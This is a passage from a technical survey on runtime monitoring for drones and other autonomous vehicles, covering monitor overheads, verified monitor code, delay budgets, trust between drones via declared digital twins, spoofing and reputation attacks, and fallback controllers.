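Time windows add to the cost in another way. Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, use the "horizon" H of a formula, which is the number of steps until its verdict is certain to be available. For ◇[t₁, t₂]φ, the horizon is t₂ + 1 plus the horizon of φ. A common software method keeps a table with one row for each step up to the horizon and one column for each operator in the formula, and updates it whenever an event arrives. Time and memory per event then grow with

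H × |φ|

where |φ| is the number of operators. The 2.5-second braking deadline spans 25 steps at ten readings a second and 250 at a hundred. At the higher rate, the table is about ten times as long and the monitor updates it ten times as often, so it does about a hundred times as much work per second. The three-state deadline monitor described earlier avoids this because it stores only the time since the drone entered S4.

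Watching many vehicles means repeating the whole check for each one. *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages* (2025) reports tests of an RTLola monitor that watches the airspace around a drone for other drones. Each run processed 10,000 events on a laptop processor, an Intel i7-1355U. An older interpreter, which works through the specification while it runs, took 136 milliseconds for 50 other drones and 930 milliseconds for 500. A version compiled to a program beforehand took 8 and 31 milliseconds for the same numbers of drones.

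If each of 500 drones reported its position ten times a second, and each report counted as one event, the old interpreter would keep a processor core busy 46% of the time, and the compiled monitor less than 2%. A newer interpreter slowed only from 26.6 to 27.4 milliseconds, probably because it goes straight to the drone that an event concerns instead of checking each one in turn.

Outside robotics, *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of organising this lookup while running the tests of 1,463 Python projects. The simplest method searches through everything it has seen so far. The others keep an index, and some also create a monitor only when an event occurs that could begin a violation. The most elaborate method was the fastest in 69% of the projects, but in 849 of them all four finished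 within two seconds of each other.

A drone could similarly start a separation check only when another drone comes within, say, 200 metres, and delete the check when that drone leaves this range. A traffic service needs this more than a single drone does, because with 1,000 drones the service has 499,500 pairs to check, while each drone has 999 others to check.

### Figures from monitors built for aircraft

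Much of the work on aircraft monitors uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. R2U2, a temporal-logic monitor for uncrewed aircraft, was an early example. The FPGA is separate from the autopilot and shares no processor time or memory with it, so the monitor can't slow the flight software down. The FPGA also evaluates independent rules in parallel. Schirmer adds that the depth of the circuit fixes the running time, whereas engineers have to work out the worst-case running time of software separately.

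*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes three sets of rules compiled for superARTIS, a large research helicopter of the German Aerospace Center that can carry 85 kg. The rules covered a geofence, the validity of sensor readings, and the agreement between satellite positions and measured acceleration. Each set needed at most 600 bytes of memory. The design software estimated power consumption at about 0.15 watts when idle and at most 2.1 watts at peak, which is negligible for a helicopter of that size. The geofence monitor checks all 12 sides of the boundary at once, so adding sides requires more circuitry but does not lengthen the delay.

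The team had tested this monitor only on replayed flight logs when the paper appeared. Schirmer reports a flight test of an RTLola geofence on an FPGA, with guarantees on its running time and memory.

Hebballi and colleagues propose putting the monitor on the same chip as the processor it watches. Their largest design handles formulas with up to 16 operators and time bounds of up to 256 steps. It would occupy 0.55 mm², about 0.13% of a typical processor, and read 1.25 billion observations a second. These figures come from chip-design software, since nobody has manufactured the monitor. That speed is useful for checking every instruction a processor executes, but superARTIS reads its sensors at most 100 times a second.

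The design also delivers each verdict after a fixed delay. In one simulation, a formula was already false at cycle 63, but the verdict came at cycle 70. That seven-cycle delay lasts a few nanoseconds at full speed, but it would last 0.7 seconds if each cycle corresponded to a sensor reading taken every 0.1 seconds.

*Chameleon* (2026) runs a learned model of the vehicle on board to help the vehicle recover from attacks that corrupt its memory. The table includes it, although it isn't a state-machine monitor, to show how much computation and delay a richer model can add on real hardware. The monitors in the table include two older studies of RTLola and its predecessor, Lola, *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (2020) and *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018).

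| System | Hardware | Workload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platum (2026) | Apple M4 | Upload of 100 waypoints to a simulated drone | 3.88 µs per active step |
| RTLola geofence, compiled (2025) | Intel i7-1355U | Boundary with 15 sides | 0.7 µs per event |
| RTLola airspace monitor, compiled (2025) | Intel i7-1355U | 500 other drones | 3.1 µs per event |
| Same, old interpreter | Intel i7-1355U | 500 other drones | 93 µs per event |
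| *Chameleon* (2026) | Three real robotic vehicles | Learned vehicle model | 8.5% of processor time, about 9% of onboard memory |
| RTLola on an FPGA (2020) | Xilinx ZC702 | Three rule sets for superARTIS | Under 600 bytes, at most 2.1 W |
| RTLola on an FPGA (2020) | Zynq-7010 | Data from a simulated ArduPilot drone | 0.12 W idle, 1.62 W active |
| Lola (2018) | 2.6 GHz Intel i5 | Logs of flights up to 15 minutes long | Under 1.5 MB, finished within seconds |

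The software times are averages from desktop and laptop processors. An engineer who has to guarantee a deadline needs the longest time on the drone's own processor, which none of these figures provides.

### Proving that the monitor's code is correct

A fast monitor doesn't help if its code doesn't match its rule. Scott and colleagues address this problem for Copilot, the language behind the NASA drone monitors. Copilot's compiler produces C code with no loops or recursion. The code keeps only as much history as the rule needs. It stores this history in a ring buffer, a fixed array in which the newest value overwrites the oldest. Their example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, so its buffer has five places however long it runs. The thermostat turns the heating on when the average is below 18 °C and off when it is above 21 °C.

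A second program, CopilotVerifier, then compares the generated C code with the rule. It doesn't try to prove the compiler correct for every possible rule, which would take far more work. Each time the compiler runs, CopilotVerifier proves three things about that one result:

1. At the start, the buffers in the C code contain the same values as the streams in the rule.
2. If the two match before a step, they also match after it, whatever the new sensor values are.
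3. In each step, both raise the same alarms with the same data.

Together these cover a run of any length, as in a proof by induction. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks each claim. The thermostat's step produces 44 claims, 30 of which concern whether the code stays within the bounds of its arrays. The method exposed several bugs in Copilot. In one, the generated C code gave the sign of zero as 1, while Copilot defines it as 0. A rule that used the sign of a drone's climb rate could have treated level flight as climbing.

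The proof assumes that the C compiler Clang translates the code correctly, and it covers a version compiled with almost no optimisation, though engineers may later fly an optimised one. For decimal arithmetic, it checks by default only that both sides apply the same operations in the same order, not that the result is accurate enough after rounding. It also can't detect that someone wrote the wrong rule.

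The proof doesn't cover running time or memory use either. For the drone flights, the engineers used randomised tests and memory-measuring tools to support their claim that both were bounded. They also used randomised tests to show that the monitors wouldn't crash. The paper gives no times or memory sizes from these tests. There is good reason to expect both to be small, because the code has no loops and uses fixed buffers, but we can't tell from this how long a step took on the aircraft.

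### Producing the events

The microsecond figures measure time from when the monitor receives its input. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) also reports monitor running times in the microsecond range, excluding the time taken by the language model and the network. On a drone, a comparable figure would leave out the time needed to detect an obstacle and estimate its distance.

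In Schirmer's test with the mannequins, the monitor ran on the drone's onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, using ROS 2, a framework in which separate programs exchange messages. The neural network that looked for people ran about three times a second, and the program that found objects in the laser scans ran about 20 times a second. The monitor therefore received new camera detections only about every third of a second, and a drone flying at 20 m/s covers almost seven metres in that time. Schirmer doesn't report how much processor time the monitor's cross-check took, but the check requires only a few arithmetic steps per object.

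Reusing the vehicle's own detections adds almost no computing or delay. A more independent monitor needs a separate sensor and detection program, and running them may take far more computing than the check itself.

Smoothing noisy readings adds delay but takes little computing power. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes RTLola monitors for Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric aircraft. One of them works out the current flight phase, much as a state-machine monitor has to. To decide whether the rotors are on, it averages their speeds, compares the result with a threshold, and once a second checks how often the average exceeded the threshold during the last second. This ignores brief disturbances, but the monitor can register a change more than a second late.

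Averaging distances has a similar effect. If a monitor takes ten readings a second and averages the last five, the result is roughly the distance 0.2 seconds ago. For a drone closing at 20 m/s, that overstates the current distance by four metres.

The team at Volocopter also separated the program that produces events from the monitor that checks them. The event program converts data from log files, simulators or network messages into a fixed format, so engineers don't have to change the rules when the aircraft's software changes. They can also measure how much computing and delay each program adds, which is useful because a faster monitor won't help if most of the delay comes from the conversion. The monitor for flight phases ran in the ground station during a flight test of the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry 200 kg.

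### On board, at the roadside or in the cloud

Schirmer compares monitors inside and outside the system they check. An internal monitor has direct access to internal data, a fast connection and the same clock as the system. An external monitor keeps working if the vehicle's computer fails, and its own failure can't make the vehicle fail, but it has access to less data and has to synchronise its clock.

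| Place | Delay | If the link fails | Independence from the vehicle's faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's computer | No radio link | The check continues | Low: one crash can stop both |
| Separate chip on board | No radio link | The check continues | Own processor, but often the same sensors and power supply |
| Roadside unit or ground station | Short radio link | The check stops | High with its own sensors, low if it relies on the vehicle's data |
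| Cloud | Radio link plus the wider network, often variable | The check stops | Separate computer, but usually relies on the vehicle's data |

*Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025), the paper on DATUM, puts the typical delay between a drone and its ground station at 2–5 milliseconds. In the paper's test, all the programs ran on one computer and the delay was under 0.03 milliseconds. Platum's 3.88 microseconds are at most 0.2% of the typical delay on a real link, so a faster monitor would hardly change the total. A cloud service can take much longer. Betzer and colleagues, whose TurtleBot sent its data to a twin in the cloud, list shorter delays as future work.

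A lost link is worse than a slow one. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a two-second gap in messages uses up 40 metres, the whole separation distance. A remote monitor can raise an alarm when messages stop, but it can't send that alarm to the vehicle over the broken link. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what the vehicle will do on its own if the link fails.

The amount of data sent depends on where the events come from. Ten position reports a second, at 50 bytes each, need 4 kilobits per second. Uncompressed colour video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 30 images a second needs about 660 megabits per second. Compression reduces this considerably but takes time. Computing the events on the vehicle and sending only those needs much less bandwidth, but a remote monitor that receives only events can't detect when the vehicle has interpreted the scene wrongly. A roadside unit with its own camera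 can, and it may also detect a pedestrian hidden from the car.

A monitor can run on board without disturbing the vehicle. On superARTIS, the monitor received its data from the flight logger, which already collected all the position readings and had spare capacity, so the control software didn't need to send anything extra.

It seems sensible to check the 40-metre rule and other rules with short deadlines on board, where a lost link can't stop the checks. Checks that compare many vehicles, or that build a record over hundreds of encounters, can tolerate a delay, so they suit a ground station or the cloud. An outside check of the 40-metre rule is still worthwhile because it can catch a vehicle whose own monitor has failed.

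### A delay budget

Suppose an outside monitor should warn a drone when another drone is 40 metres away. It takes ten readings a second and requires three bad readings in a row. These figures are illustrative:

| Source of delay | Time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next reading | up to 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Two confirming readings | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Radio link and network | 0.15 s | 3 m |
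| Deciding on the response | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Total | 0.5 s | 10 m |

If the drones approach each other at 20 m/s, the warning meant for 40 metres takes effect at 30 metres. The table omits the monitor's own step, which takes four microseconds, because the gap closes by less than a tenth of a millimetre in that time.

Moving the monitor on board removes the link and saves three metres. Doubling the sampling rate also saves three metres, because it halves the distances in the first two rows. But readings taken closer together are more likely to share the same error, so three consecutive readings are weaker confirmation.

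To get the warning at 40 metres, engineers can set the threshold at

D = 40 + vτ

where v is the closing speed and τ the total delay. At 20 m/s and 0.5 seconds, D is 50 metres. The threshold should change with speed. At 5 m/s, a fixed threshold of 50 metres would produce a warning at 47.5 metres, earlier than necessary, while the formula gives a threshold of 42.5.

The formula requires a good estimate of the closing speed. If a monitor computes the speed from two distances taken 0.1 seconds apart, each with an independent error of 0.5 metres, the speed has an error of about 7 m/s, and the threshold is off by 3.5 metres. Taking the distances a second apart cuts the error in speed to 0.7 m/s, but the result is an average over that second, so it lags if the drone has just accelerated.

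A warning at 40 metres is still too late if the drone has to stay 40 metres away. The threshold then has to include the braking distance:

D = 40 + vτ + v²/2b

Here b is the braking rate, and the other drone hovers. With b = 4 m/s² and the same delay of 0.5 seconds, the thresholds are:

| Closing speed | Covered during the delay | Covered while braking | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | 45.6 m |
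| 10 m/s | 5 m | 12.5 m | 57.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 50 m | 100 m |

At 20 m/s, a drone that received its warning at 40 metres would hit the other drone. Engineers should also add a margin for errors in the measured distance, and more if the drone might still be accelerating when the violation begins. An acceleration of 2 m/s² during the half-second delay raises the speed to 21 m/s and the threshold to about 105 metres.

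The delay in these formulas should be close to the longest that can occur, not the average. If the link usually takes 0.15 seconds but occasionally takes 0.6, the total rises to 0.95 seconds and the drones get 19 metres closer, instead of 10, before the response begins. Some monitors add further delay. On superARTIS, when the monitor evaluated rules at fixed intervals, it could detect a violation between two messages from the aircraft but could not report it until the next message arrived. Engineers can measure the total delay by introducing a violation at a known time and recording when the vehicle begins to respond.

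## What if a vehicle's declared twin or its data are false?

Even a fast, correctly programmed monitor can give a wrong verdict if its inputs are false. The drone under suspicion supplies its own twin, so the twin may be misleading. The position reports the monitor compares with the twin may also be forged or mistaken. Iqbal and Buhnova haven't tested their trust protocol against deception, so the detection rates in this section come from simulations of related monitors.

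### How one drone decides to trust another

In the protocol of Iqbal and Buhnova, a drone treats an unfamiliar drone as a black box that might be malicious. It then takes five steps:

1. It asks the other drone to declare its behaviour in the form of a twin.
2. It inspects the twin for suspicious actions.
3. If it finds none, it lets the other drone come near.
4. It compares the other drone's actual behaviour with the twin.
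5. It keeps its trust while the two match. If they don't, it withdraws its trust and reports the incident to an authority.

The inspection matters because the drones are already close together when the comparison starts. Buhnova (2022) points out in *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* that a drone can't safely gather much experience of another at close range, because the other drone might misbehave and hit it.

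Iqbal and colleagues call the result of a drone's own checks direct trust. Indirect trust comes from reputation, which combines what other drones and an authority have recorded about past encounters. The direct check is supposed to show whether the drone being checked is honest, meaning that its behaviour is consistent with what it declared, and open, meaning that it is transparent about what it intends to do.

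However, the comparison tests only honesty. A drone can declare a twin that allows every manoeuvre at every speed. Nothing it does will contradict that twin, so it counts as perfectly honest and passes every check, even if it hits another drone.

### Checking the twin against the safety rules

The receiving drone can reject such a twin in step 2 if it checks that everything the twin allows also satisfies the safety rules. The set of all traces that a machine allows is its language, so this test is known as language inclusion:

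L(twin) ⊆ L(rules)

*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) uses the same idea for software components. It treats an implementation as a set of runs, and one implementation refines another if every run of the first is also a run of the second.

One example is the rule that a drone must not accelerate while another drone is near. A machine for this rule has three states, Free, Close and Broken. The event "drone near" moves it from Free to Close, and "path clear" moves it back. If "accelerate" arrives while the machine is in Close, it moves to Broken and stays there.

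Twin A has two states, Cruising and Avoiding. It may accelerate or brake in Cruising. The event "drone near" moves it to Avoiding, where it may only brake until "path clear" returns it to Cruising. Twin B has one state, Flying, which allows every event. A checker runs each twin alongside the rule machine and lists every pair of states they can reach together.

| Twin | Reachable pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
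| A | Cruising and Free; Avoiding and Close | Accepted |
| B | Flying and Free; Flying and Close; Flying and Broken | Rejected, because it allows "drone near" followed by "accelerate" |

If the rule machine is deterministic, the number of pairs is at most the product of the two machines' state counts. A 23-state twin and this three-state rule give at most 69 pairs. Two drones that come into radio range at 500 metres and approach each other at 30 m/s have about 15 seconds before they are 40 metres apart, which is plenty of time to check 69 pairs.

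Twins with clocks and distances in their guards need more powerful tools. *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (2022) checks whether one robot mission specification is stricter than another by turning the question into a model-checking problem. Some tools can't always determine the answer. If the procedure in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) confirms an inclusion, the inclusion holds, but "False" means only that the procedure found no proof. A drone that gets this result should keep its distance, but the result doesn't justify reporting the sender.

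An authority could also check a twin once and sign it, so that the receiving drone wouldn't have to check it. The sender would then need a new signature whenever it changed its declared behaviour during a flight.

The inclusion test rejects an unsafe twin only if the rules forbid its unsafe behavior. The unsafe twin in the earlier worked example would pass a test against a rule with the same distances, so the rules have to include braking distance.

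Even under good rules, a drone can declare a twin that allows exactly what the rules allow. Comparing the drone with that twin only repeats the safety check, so the comparison loses its main advantage, early warning. Receiving drones should therefore also require a minimum level of detail in the twin. One possible measure is how tightly the twin limits the drone's future position. If a twin fixes the heading and allows speeds of 9–11 m/s, the drone's possible positions after five seconds span 10 metres. With the same fixed heading and speeds of 0–20 m/s, they span 100 metres.

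A drone can't pass the test by declaring an overly strict twin either. A twin that only allows hovering would satisfy the separation rule if other aircraft kept away, but the drone would violate the twin as soon as it moved.

### Rules from the mission instead of the suspect

*BRIoT* (Sharma, You and colleagues, 2019) avoids permissive twins by deriving the rules from a drone's mission specification. A peer drone watches for violations. The paper's example is a military drone with 13 rules. One rule allows it to lower its landing gear only at its home air base, and another compares the data it reports with the peer drone's own data. Each rule is either broken or intact, so the state machine has 2¹³ = 8,192 states, and only the one with no broken rules is safe. Before the flight, a software tool checks that the rules are correct and cover the listed threats.

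Sharma and colleagues tested this in a MATLAB simulation and compared it with BRUIDS, an earlier system that Mitchell and Chen described in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection of Malicious Unmanned Air Vehicles Using Behavior Rule Specifications* (2014).

| System | Misbehaviour detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BRUIDS | 77% | 5.9% |
| BRIoT, localised errors | 86% | 4.5% |
| BRIoT, non-localised errors | 98% | 4.0% |

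These figures are averages over ten 100-second periods with one simulated drone, and the simulation left out communication delays and realistic noise. The best result came from the setting with non-localised errors, which is odd because, according to the text, such errors make the system perform worse. The figures show that rule-based observation can work in principle, but they are a poor guide to how often it would fail in real traffic.

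Mitchell and Chen studied reckless, random and opportunistic attackers. Stricter detection missed fewer of the random and opportunistic ones but raised more false alarms.

### Complying until it matters

A drone can also declare a detailed and safe twin, follow it for months, and then break it on a flight where the stakes are high. Reputation offers little protection against this. The parcel drone in Iqbal and Buhnova's example has 57 operations on record. Even if it had committed no violations in those operations, its true violation rate could be as high as 5% (at the usual 95% confidence level). That calculation also assumes the drone behaves the same way whatever is at stake. An attacker can choose when to misbehave, which breaks this assumption, so a longer record doesn't solve the problem.

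Buhnova describes several ways to manipulate a reputation system:

- In an on-off attack, a participant alternates between good and bad behaviour to avoid a low score.
- In an opportunistic attack, it behaves especially well when its score has fallen too far.
- In whitewashing, it leaves and rejoins under a new identity to lose its bad record.
- In bad-mouthing, a group lowers an honest participant's score with false reports.
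- In ballot-stuffing, a group raises a bad participant's score with false praise.

Whitewashing makes it hard to choose a starting score for newcomers. Existing systems start them between 0 and 0.5 (neutral). If the starting score is near 0.5, a drone with a bad record gains by rejoining under a new identity, but if it is near 0, honest newcomers may never get the encounters they need to earn trust. The registration number in Iqbal and Buhnova's twin helps if a regulator issues it and an operator can't easily get a second one.

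A high average score can hide one deliberate collision, just as a high match percentage can hide a few dangerous seconds. A score should therefore give more weight to encounters in which a violation could do serious harm, even if they are few.

Bad-mouthing, or falsely reporting an honest drone, is a particular danger for this protocol because its last step is a report to an authority. The authority could require each reporting drone to submit the twin and the recorded trace, so that others can repeat the comparison. But the reporter may have forged the trace, so agreement between several unrelated observers is better evidence. Buhnova also warns that a sensitive compliance check may lead drones to report an honest drone whose twin was slightly inaccurate. She recommends collecting evidence over a long period, which the test of declared success rates also requires.

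### False positions

A position report can be false because the operator forged it, because someone else altered it on the way, or because the drone's own position estimate is wrong. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes one cause of such errors, GPS spoofing, in which counterfeit satellite signals lead a receiver to report the wrong position. A digital signature proves who sent the report and protects it from alteration on the way, but the position in it may still be wrong.

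The receiving drone can check another drone's declared twin and data against an independent measurement, for example from its own radar. The remedy is the same for an onboard monitor that shares the autopilot's mistakes. A single distance measurement only places the other drone somewhere on a sphere around the sensor, so checking its route also requires a direction or a second observer.

Onboard monitors can use more data. A version of R2U2, the aircraft monitor mentioned earlier, reads GPS data, commands from the ground station, sensor readings, actuator outputs and the status of the flight software. Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier designed it to detect patterns of attack across all these data. It can protect an honest operator's drone from an outside attacker, but other drones can't rely on it to expose a dishonest operator, who may also control the monitor.

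Drones that check one another's positions share a blind spot. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated a group of drones that compare their satellite positions with measured distances between them. If z₁ and z₂ are the reported positions of two drones, and both are wrong by the same amount c, then

(z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂

If all the reported positions are shifted by the same distance in the same direction, the error cancels, and the distances between vehicles still agree with those positions. One cooperative check that relies on these distances flagged only 1.7% of the shifted cases, below its 5% false-alarm level, so it was useless against this error.

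If every drone's reported position is shifted by the same amount, the calculated distances between the drones don't change, so a 40-metre rule within the group still works. The danger is that the drones misjudge their distance from everything outside the group, such as buildings, no-fly zones and aircraft whose reported positions are correct.

To detect and correct the shift, at least one drone needs an absolute reference that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a fixed radio beacon or a camera that recognises landmarks. Park and Yoo combined references on some drones with the measured distances between all the drones. When the satellite positions were off by about 10 metres, this method located the drones that had no reference with a median error of 0.39 metres. But references can fail together, and in one simulation a 10% rate of shared failure cut detection from 100% to 17%.

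### Slow deviations from a physical model

Many attack detectors calculate the residual, which is the difference between a sensor reading and a physical model's prediction, and flag an attack when it exceeds a threshold like those in the fidelity checks. This works well for sudden jumps, but an error that grows slowly may never produce a large residual.

One reason a slowly drifting false position can go undetected is that the drone's position estimate follows its measurements. Suppose the false position drifts by 5 cm per second and the estimate follows it with a lag of four seconds. The residual between them settles at 20 cm, well within normal satellite error, but after three minutes the drone is nine metres from where it should be.

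*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* finds the same weakness in simple signal and sensor checks, which suit small drones because they need little computing. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) works out which false measurements could escape detection at intersections used by self-driving cars. A false measurement escapes if it lies within the range of predicted values, widened by the detector's threshold. A smaller threshold leaves less room for false data but usually causes more false alarms. Disturbances and human-driven cars make the predictions less certain, which leaves more room for false data.

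Averaging can bring out a small but persistent residual. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, tested this on a simulated quadcopter with the PX4 autopilot. Their monitor runs outside the autopilot and reads standard telemetry. It predicts the next state from the current state and the control commands, measures the difference, and averages it over a short window. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds

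μ + 2.5σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that average in normal flight.

When the bias in the motion sensors grew slowly, the monitor raised an alarm after about 12 seconds. A detector that looked at individual residuals took about 40 seconds, by which time the drone was visibly off course. When the control loop had irregular delays, the monitor took about eight seconds. Its threshold may be too low for routine use, because if the averages follow a bell curve, a healthy drone exceeds it 0.6% of the time, or about 22 seconds in every hour.

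Park and Yoo also analysed residuals from simulated ArduPilot flights after the flights had ended. They detected the false drift in all 20 attacked flights at each speed they tried, from 2 to 20 cm per second, while the autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm. They also got one false alarm in ten normal flights. With so few flights, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Such an alarm doesn't show where the drone really is, so the drone can't correct its course from the alarm alone.

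*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) describes another way to detect gradual errors, which is to monitor the values that a learned navigation program assigns to its possible actions and look for when their pattern changes. The paper reports that this method detects gradual attacks that conventional detectors miss.

Even an independent reference can't reveal arbitrarily slow errors, because the reference itself may drift. Suppose its error can grow at a rate γ over a flight of length T. To avoid false alarms, the detector has to tolerate a discrepancy of γT. If the reference happens to drift in the same direction as the false position, it hides another γT. A false position that starts to drift at time s, at speed v, is therefore detectable only if v(T − s) > 2γT, or

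v > 2γ/(1 − s/T)

If a false position starts to drift a quarter of the way through the flight, the limit on undetected drift is 2.67γ, where γ is the reference's own drift rate. In Park and Yoo's simulations the limit was about 2.66γ plus 1.3 cm per second, and they attribute the additional 1.3 cm to noise in individual readings. With a reference that drifts by 1 cm per second, a false position could therefore move almost 2.4 metres a minute without detection. With a fixed beacon that doesn't drift, only the 1.3 cm per second due to noise remains.

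### What a shared twin reveals

The remedies for a vague twin require disclosing more information, but a competitor or an attacker may also obtain anything in the twin. Iqbal and Buhnova expect drones to exchange only limited information, both for this reason and because short messages are faster to send.

In the 2024 version of their work on the small fixed-wing drone, Huang and colleagues examine what an eavesdropper could learn from its messages. Non-interference, a strict security property, requires that secret inputs have no effect on anything an outsider can observe. A useful twin can hardly meet this requirement, because its messages depend on the drone's condition. Huang and colleagues therefore allow some leakage and measure how well an eavesdropper could learn one secret, the average damage each type of manoeuvre does to the drone.

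They assume that the eavesdropper sees the drone's exact health before and after each manoeuvre, and that the damage follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events. Let λ be the average damage from one type of manoeuvre. The eavesdropper adds up the damage from N such manoeuvres and divides by N. The probability that this estimate is wrong by at least ε is then at most

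λ/(Nε²)

Suppose λ is 0.05 health points per aggressive turn and the eavesdropper wants to be within 0.02 of that value.

| Observed turns | Upper limit on the probability of missing by 0.02 or more | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None (the formula gives 125%) | 0.022 |
| 500 | 25% | 0.010 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 0.004 |

The formula that Huang and colleagues present as a statistical guarantee about leakage limits how often the eavesdropper fails. It doesn't guarantee secrecy, because for that the drone's operator needs a limit on how often the eavesdropper succeeds. After 100 turns the formula sets no useful limit, but under the same assumptions the eavesdropper's estimate is already within 0.02 of the true value about half the time.

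The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, is more useful to the operator. It implies that no unbiased method of estimating λ can have a typical error below √(λ/N), the typical error of the simple average. As a share of λ, this error is 1/√(λN), so it depends on the total damage the eavesdropper has seen. Health runs from 100 to 0, so an unrepaired drone can lose at most 100 points. An eavesdropper who follows one such drone for its whole life therefore has a typical error of at least about 10%. Following 25 identical drones can reduce it to 2%.

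Exact health values are better left out of the twin, because the drone that receives it may itself be the eavesdropper, and encryption only keeps out other listeners. A nearby drone needs only a guaranteed minimum for how hard its neighbour can brake. The planned path for the next ten seconds can be precise, because nearby drones will soon see it anyway. A passing drone doesn't need the rest of the route, which could reveal a customer's address.

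## What happens when a check fails, on board and in traffic management?

In Iqbal and Buhnova's trust protocol, a drone that detects a mismatch withdraws its trust in the other drone and reports it. These responses are mild, partly because one drone can't operate another's controls. An onboard monitor can do much more, including taking control from the autopilot, so a wrong verdict from it can do more harm. The table lists the responses from mildest to most forceful.

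| Response | Drone example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Save the trace for an engineer | A little of the engineer's time |
| Warn | Alert the pilot | The pilot learns to ignore alerts |
| Report | Notify an authority or nearby operators | Others change their plans for nothing |
| Lower trust | Reduce the other drone's score | An honest drone loses access to shared airspace |
| Keep away | Fly around the other drone | A longer flight |
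| Slow down | Halve the drone's own speed | Delay and a flatter battery |
| Stop | Hover, or land at once | A drone behind may hit it, or it may land on a road |
| Hand over control | A simpler controller replaces the autopilot | The mission fails, perhaps in the middle of a manoeuvre |

The right response depends on which check failed. In the earlier example, a drone aborted its landing because a dog had run onto the pad, but its twin had no transition for aborting. Logging the mismatch would do no harm, but a monitor that blocks every transition missing from the twin would force the drone to land on the dog. A departure from the twin seems a good reason to warn, report or keep away, but stronger responses should depend on a safety rule.

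### Handing control to a simpler controller

The most forceful response to a failed check is to hand control to a simple, verified controller, and engineers have worked out this response most carefully. A complex controller can fly the vehicle, even if nobody can verify it, as long as the simple one can still rescue the vehicle. The complex controller might be a neural network that plans efficient routes, and the simple one might only brake and hover. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. The standards organisation ASTM describes a version for aircraft, called run-time assurance, in its standard F3269.

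The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the vehicle's state, preferably from sensors that the complex controller doesn't use.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if the complex controller stayed in charge until the next check.
4. If it could, a switch passes the proposed command to the motors.
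5. If it couldn't, the switch connects the backup, which stays in charge until a separate condition for returning is true.

The third step determines whether the switch happens early enough. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the vehicle safe from there. The vehicle's current state must be recoverable, and so must every state it could reach before the backup takes effect.

For the 40-metre rule, with the other drone hovering, the braking condition from the ModelPlex example works with two changes. The acceleration a is now the strongest the complex controller can command, not the one it has chosen, and the interval becomes τ, the longest time from one check until the backup could take effect after the next. With b as the backup's braking rate, the complex controller may stay in charge if

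d − 40 ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/2b

With a closing speed v = 10 m/s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the right-hand side is 20.4 metres, so the switch has to act below 60.4 metres.

Returning control to the complex controller as soon as the check passes again may be unsafe. Suppose the check barely passes at 60.4 metres, and the drone holds a steady 10 m/s until the backup takes over half a second later. The backup stops it 42.9 metres from the other drone. At a standstill, the formula requires only 40.4 metres, so the condition for switching to the backup is no longer met. If the complex controller regained control at once, it could start towards the other drone again, and the two controllers would alternate while the drone gradually moved closer.

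The condition for returning therefore has to be stricter than the condition for staying. Engineers might require a separation of at least 65 metres for five seconds. But then a drone hovering 42.9 metres from another will never get control back if the other drone stays where it is, so either the backup must also be able to retreat or a human has to decide.

The guarantee depends on the backup being safe. Hovering can be a backup for a multirotor drone but not for a fixed-wing one, and stopping in a motorway lane doesn't by itself make a car safe. If wear limits the drone's braking to 3 m/s², the switch has to act at 65.4 metres instead of 60.4.

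### Changing the command

A monitor can also correct individual commands while the main controller stays in charge, which engineers call runtime enforcement. Platum is a simple example that blocks MAVLink messages arriving in the wrong order. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) presented a more elaborate one in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* and tested it on an assistive care robot, not on a vehicle.

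One approach uses abstract state machines, which extend finite-state machines by letting a state contain structured data, such as a table of patients and their exercises. Each transition is a rule of the form "if condition then updates", and all its updates happen at once. A separate program runs the machine alongside the robot. It reads what is happening, works out which rules apply, and steers the robot's actions. Engineers can add or remove rules without rewriting the robot's main software.

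The rules have a default and a list of exceptions. In one of the nine, if a patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The exceptions are:

- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages the patient.
- If it has already done so, it asks the patient for input on a screen.
- If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

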